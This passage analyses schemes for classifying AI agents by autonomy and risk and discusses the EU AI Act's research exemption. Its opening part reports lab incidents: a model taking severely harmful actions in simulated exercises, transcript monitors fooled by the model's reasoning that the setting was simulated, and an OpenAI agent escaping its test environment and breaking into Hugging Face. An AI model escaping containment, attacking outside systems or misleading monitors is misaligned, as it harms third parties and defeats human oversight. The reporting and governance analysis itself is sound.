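This makes it risky to apply an error rate from one setting to another. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. But in a simulated version of an exercise with no permitted solution, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company is cautious about these figures because the replication really was a simulation.

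A monitoring system can also misjudge the stakes. Anthropic found that new monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Any scheme that considers the environment should therefore verify it independently rather than rely on the agent's description.

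### The dispute over the research exemption

The EU AI Act may not have applied to these tests. *Article 2* exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The Commission's AI Office has asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their incidents. In OpenAI's case, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the legal arguments reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that treating an escaped agent as "put into service" would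 be a stretch. An unnamed Commission official says the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the wording better. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its intended purpose, either for first use or for the provider's own use, and an accidental break-in is neither. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly help the Commission either. The Act uses that term for temporary tests that a provider plans outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check compliance, and a leaking simulation doesn't easily fit that description.

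The Commission made a better argument when it told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. On this view, the escape can be evidence that the provider of a model covered by the Act managed the risks badly during development, even if the escape doesn't count as a release. This argument works best for models that the company also puts on the market. Three of the four models in Anthropic's assessment were versions of its production models, but the fourth was an internal research model.

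The EU AI Act might still cover an internal model if employees were already using it for their work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the testing exemption ends when a system is first deployed, inside or outside the company, though it is unclear which earlier activities the exemption covers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they never released it. This matters for OpenAI because, according to its technical report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

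The AI Act's exemption for purely scientific research is probably narrower than companies would like. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes product development from small-scale scientific experiments under controlled conditions. A security test with an accidental internet connection would hardly count as controlled. But Pistillo leaves open how much the comparison should guide interpretation of the Act, and some scientific projects are very large.

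The Act's testing exemption depends on the stage of development, so a highly autonomous model in a badly isolated test can fall outside the Act while a harmless chatbot on the market has transparency duties. The exemption is useful because developers need to study dangerous behaviour before release, but legislators could keep most of that benefit by exempting only tests that cannot reach outside systems. California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

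Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, although Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reports. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an earlier escape in May.

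The AI Office sent its requests after both companies volunteered documents that it found insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). As of 6 December 2026, it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

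## Schemes that combine autonomy with risk or impact

An agent that pays invoices can be dangerous because the payments are large, because nobody checks them, or for both reasons. A class based on one variable does not show which reason applies, so some schemes record several variables for each system. These schemes differ most in how they turn the variables into a decision, and some leave that step to the user.

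### Listing the dimensions side by side

The OECD (2022) published its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* to help policymakers describe systems in the settings where people use them. The framework has 37 criteria in five dimensions:

- **People & Planet:** who uses the system, whom it affects, whether they can opt out or challenge the output, and its effects on human rights, well-being and jobs
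- **Economic Context:** the industry, the business function, how widely the system is deployed and whether a failure would disrupt essential services
- **Data & Input:** where the data come from, whether they identify people and how good they are
- **AI Model:** how the model was built, whether it keeps learning and how well users can understand it
- **Task & Output:** what the system does and how autonomously it acts

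Autonomy is one criterion in the last dimension, while most effects on people are in the first. For the applicant-ranking tool, a user would record that a recruiter acts on the output, that applicants probably can't opt out, and that the tool could lead to discrimination.

The OECD framework produces a description of an AI system, with no score or tier. The OECD left a weighted risk assessment tool to later work, although two British health bodies were already adapting the framework to decide which medical technologies to assess first. The framework is an example of the Matrix model and shares that model's drawback of requiring more staff time.

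According to the OECD, developers can apply its framework's dimensions on data, model and task before release, but those on people and economic context only make sense once the system is in use. The developer of a general-purpose agent can therefore state the agent's intended level of autonomy before anyone knows whom it will affect.

### Profiles of agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses fewer dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. *Efficacy* is an agent's power to change its environment. The *principal* is whoever directs the agent, usually a person.

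| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy (examples) | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Automates one task | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Automates several tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Small effects through human intermediaries | One goal that takes a longer series of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
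| 3 | Does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | Small effects on the physical world | Divides a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances | Substantial effects on the physical world | Balances many difficult subgoals | Most human cognitive tasks |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Near-total control of a physical environment | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

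They profile a Waymo driverless car as autonomy 4, efficacy 4, goal complexity 4 and generality 2. The car drives itself in the conditions it is built for, though it may request remote help in unusual cases. It moves through real traffic, where its actions are hard to undo. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route, but it can only drive.

Efficacy itself combines two ranks. Its level is based on the sum of 1 to 3 points for the strength of the agent's effects and 0 points for a simulated environment, 1 for one where humans carry out the agent's suggestions, or 2 for the physical world. An agent with complete control of a computer game therefore gets the same score (3 + 0) as a robot arm with a few limited movements beside a factory worker (1 + 2), although few safety inspectors would consider them equally urgent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic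 and accept that its weights may need to change.

The environments also fit software agents badly. An agent that transfers money through a bank's software needs no human intermediary, but it doesn't touch a physical object. A scheme for agents should have a clear place for this case, since this is one of the most common ways agents do damage.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each dimension of an agent's profile to a different kind of safeguard instead of converting the profile into a single tier. Higher autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and higher efficacy for stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent is doing what people want, so they require better evaluation methods. Regulators can use generality to decide whether rules for one industry are enough. This approach makes good use of the profile's extra information, because a company could learn from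 a single tier that its agent needed strict control, but not what kind.

### From twelve scores to a tier

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, do produce a tier. Their procedure is for organisations that build their own agents:

1. The user records the agent's name, industry, region and type. There are seven types, such as coding assistants and transaction agents.
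2. The user ticks which of six properties the agent has, including a goal, perception and the ability to act. This shows how agentic it is but doesn't affect the tier.
3. The user chooses one of the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high.
4. The user scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.
5. The user ticks additional factors, such as credit decisions or personal data. These influence the recommended controls but not the tier.

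The table shows the two ends of each dimension and the scores that Liu and colleagues give a typical decision support system, which advises a human.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 1 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
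| Action authority | Reads or advises | Executes transactions | 1 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
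| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or highly valuable data | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | No accumulation | Builds up across sessions | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Many tools or external routes | 1 |

An agent is in Tier 3, the highest, if any score is 3 or its autonomy level is 5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2, and in Tier 1 only if every score is 1. An autonomy level of 3 or 4 can also move a borderline case from Tier 1 to Tier 2. A group of agents gets the tier of its riskiest member.

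The decision support system has 17 points, an average of 1.42, which is below the 1.5 that Liu and colleagues use to separate low from medium risk. But its score of 3 for data puts it in Tier 3. They designed the rule so that low scores could not hide a serious hazard. The average never decides a tier, because any score of 2 or 3 already does, and if every score is 1, the average is also 1.

The recommended controls for Tier 1 include documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as limits on behaviour and a way to shut the agent down. Tier 3 calls for outside validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and possibly board approval.

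Liu and colleagues apply the procedure to one typical profile of each type, but these are illustrations, not assessments of real systems. They report no test of whether two people would reach the same tier or whether agents in higher tiers cause more harm. The illustrations themselves suggest some problems:

- None of the seven profiles is in Tier 1. Remembering the current conversation is enough for a 2, so even a tool that only suggests code is in Tier 2, although a separate table in the same paper gives Tier 1 as the expected result for such tools.
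- The transaction agent gets 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises, although the text describes agents that make purchases and payments. A score of 3 would fit the definition better and would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3.
- No dimension measures how badly a failure would hurt one person. Blast radius is about how far the harm spreads. A tool that advises on a family's housing benefit would probably still reach Tier 3, but because of its confidential data and not because the family could lose its home.

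A rule that uses only the highest of twelve scores is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, and an assessor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each dimension. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. An assessor who wants a lower tier may also need to change only one score, as with the decision support system.

### Singapore's factors

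Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 to guide organisations, and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Raji and Bashir write in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) that it appears to be the only formal framework dedicated to agentic AI, though they reviewed academic papers and could have missed guidance from other governments.

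IMDA keeps an agent's autonomy apart from its "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. It then divides the factors in a risk assessment into two groups:

| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the use can tolerate | The agent's autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | The complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Access to external systems |
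| The scope of the agent's actions | Whether an outside company provides or operates the agent |
| Whether the actions are reversible | The complexity of the whole system |

ARC has counterparts to most of these factors but treats autonomy differently. An agent that archives newsletters without asking anyone would be in ARC's top tier because of its autonomy alone. For IMDA, autonomy only makes an error more likely, so the risk stays low if the error hardly matters. This is closer to the harm model, in which fewer checks multiply the harm from each mistake. But IMDA sets no scores or tiers, so each organisation has to use its own judgement to combine the factors.

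A case study in the framework describes how the software company Dayos did this for an agent that handles requests to its IT department. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores determine how much autonomy the agent gets:

- For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent works without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the solution, and a reviewer later audits a sample.
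- For about 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it.
- For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

Autonomy is a result of this classification, whereas in ARC it is an input. Canada's directive works similarly when it requires a human decision at the higher impact levels. The approach suits a company that controls the agent's settings, because the company can choose them once it knows what is at stake.

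Dayos still has to judge the stakes correctly. A password reset is easy to undo, but if an impostor asked for it, nobody can take back any files the impostor copied in the meantime. The case study reports that replacing the old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licences, but it gives no error rates, so it is not evidence that the tiers work.

### Tracking systems instead of sorting them once

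All these schemes describe an agent at one moment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a new assessment whenever the agent's tools or setting change. Engin and Hand think that is not enough, because a system's role can also change when nobody has altered it. In their view, organisations should continuously track three things:

- *Decision authority* is who really makes the decisions.
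- *Process autonomy* is how far the system runs without human intervention.
- *Accountability* is how responsibility is distributed among the people and organisations involved.

A system's authority and process autonomy can differ greatly. A bank's fraud software may check millions of payments without human help but only flag suspicious ones for staff. If the bank lets the same software decline payments, its process autonomy hardly changes, but its authority rises sharply and it needs stronger safeguards.

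Engin and Hand also describe thresholds at which oversight should change. One is when people can no longer check every output and the organisation has to start checking samples. Another is when a system that used to give advice in effect starts making the decisions, like the clinical software that doctors rarely override.

Law needs fixed thresholds, which continuous measurements alone don't provide. A company must know which duties apply before it sells a product, and a court can't fine it merely because its system's measurements have changed. Engin and Hand agree that categories are necessary and propose to define them as adjustable cut-offs on those measurements. Doctors, for instance, calculate body mass index from height and weight and call a patient overweight from 25 and obese from 30. Banks raise or lower the credit score they require as the economy changes. The AI Act's tiers could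 similarly set the basic duties, with continuous tracking used to adjust oversight within each tier.

This answer is reasonable for oversight within a tier, but the comparisons make it look easier than it is. Accountability, unlike height and weight, has no units. It is an arrangement among people, and it isn't clear what a higher or lower value would mean. Engin and Hand admit that nobody has yet worked out how to measure a system's position on the three dimensions. Moving a cut-off also has wider effects for a regulator than for a bank. A bank changes only its own decisions, while a regulator changes the legal duties of companies that may have planned around the old cut-off for years.

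A law could use the measurements more cautiously, to trigger a review. For example, if doctors overrode a diagnostic tool in fewer than 1% of cases for six months, the hospital would have to check whether they were still making their own diagnoses. The tool's legal class would stay the same unless the review found a reason to change it.

### Whether the extra dimensions earn their cost

Adding autonomy to a scheme is worthwhile only if it changes what people do. Removing the autonomy level and the autonomy score from ARC's seven illustrative profiles wouldn't change any of their tiers, because each has an equally high score on another dimension. Seven profiles chosen by the designers can't settle whether autonomy is worth adding, but they show how easily one of twelve dimensions can be redundant.

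An earlier proposal, *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024), has a similar weakness. It lists autonomy and potential impact among four key attributes of an agent, but describes its four risk tiers mostly by use and expected harm. It classes medical diagnosis as high-risk and personal assistants as minimal-risk, apparently regardless of how autonomous the agent is.

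Autonomy should matter most when the stakes are moderate. An impact score would not reflect the 90-fold difference in the harm model between an agent whose owner approves every action and one whose owner only observes. For the newsletter agent, adding autonomy to the classification is counterproductive, because it requires outside validation and reporting for a system that can hardly hurt anyone.

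A scheme with several dimensions can also count the same hazard more than once. The OECD describes its dimensions as independent but adds that they affect one another. Liu and colleagues give their tool-using agent a 3 for system reach and a 3 for data egress, both because it calls outside services. If they added the scores, that feature would contribute six points, but they use only the highest score, which is 3 either way.

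IMDA also lists external access as a factor in both likelihood and impact, which is easier to defend. An agent connected to the web is more likely to encounter malicious instructions, and it can leak data to outsiders. System complexity is more doubtful as a separate factor, because IMDA says it can result from a difficult task combined with high autonomy, and both of those are already on the same list.

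Extra dimensions clearly add work, and their benefit is uncertain. In the Georgetown test, people who had to classify nine characteristics were consistent about autonomy for only one system in seven. No published study compares harm at organisations that use a combined scheme with harm at those that use a simpler one. Until one does, the best reason to add a dimension is that a particular safeguard depends on it. Dayos, for example, asks only three questions about each type of request, and the answers directly determine what the agent may do.

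### Adding scores or letting impact decide

How a scheme combines dimensions can matter more than which dimensions it uses. For example, a regulator that scores autonomy and impact from 1 to 3 each could put a system in the top tier if the scores add up to at least 5, if either score is 3, or only if impact is 3.

| System | Autonomy | Impact | Sum of at least 5 | Either score is 3 | Impact is 3 |
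|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranking for a recruiter | 1 | 3 | No (4) | Yes | Yes |
| Spam filter | 3 | 1 | No (4) | Yes | No |
| Agent that pays small bills without approval | 3 | 2 | Yes (5) | Yes | No |

The ranking tool shows the problem with adding the scores. The tool has the highest possible impact score, but the recruiter's presence lowers its total to 4 and keeps it out of the top tier, even if the recruiter never opens most of the files. The regulator can't fix this by lowering the cut-off, because the spam filter also has 4 points and any cut-off that includes one system includes the other.

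If impact alone is enough to put a system in the top tier, the ranking tool belongs there and the filter doesn't. This is the better basic rule where people need protection from serious decisions, because a company can't escape it by adding a reviewer. But the result then depends on one judgement, the impact score, so someone outside the company should be able to check it. The rule also leaves out the bill-paying agent, whose mistakes are each small but could add up overnight.

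The regulator could cover that agent with a second rule that puts medium-impact systems in the top tier when their autonomy is high. Two variables with three levels each give only nine combinations, so legislators could debate each one and print the results in a small table. ARC's twelve dimensions give 3^12, or 531,441, possible combinations, so its designers need a formula.

A scheme that uses the highest score can still keep some information about the other scores. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) grades a system by its worst result and adds a note on how widespread the problem is. In its example, a language model revealed private email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the attacks became stronger. These results have severities of 1, 4 and 5. The average is 3.3, but the 5 gives the model the worst grade, E. The model also gets the note "systemic"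 because two of the three results were serious. Those two came from weaker and stronger versions of the same attack, so the note partly counts one weakness twice.

A regulator that classifies systems by both impact and autonomy can also save work by assessing impact first. High-impact systems go in the top tier and low-impact systems are excluded from the scheme, whatever their autonomy. Only medium-impact systems need an autonomy score to settle their tier, although companies that use high- or low-impact systems still have to decide how closely to supervise them.
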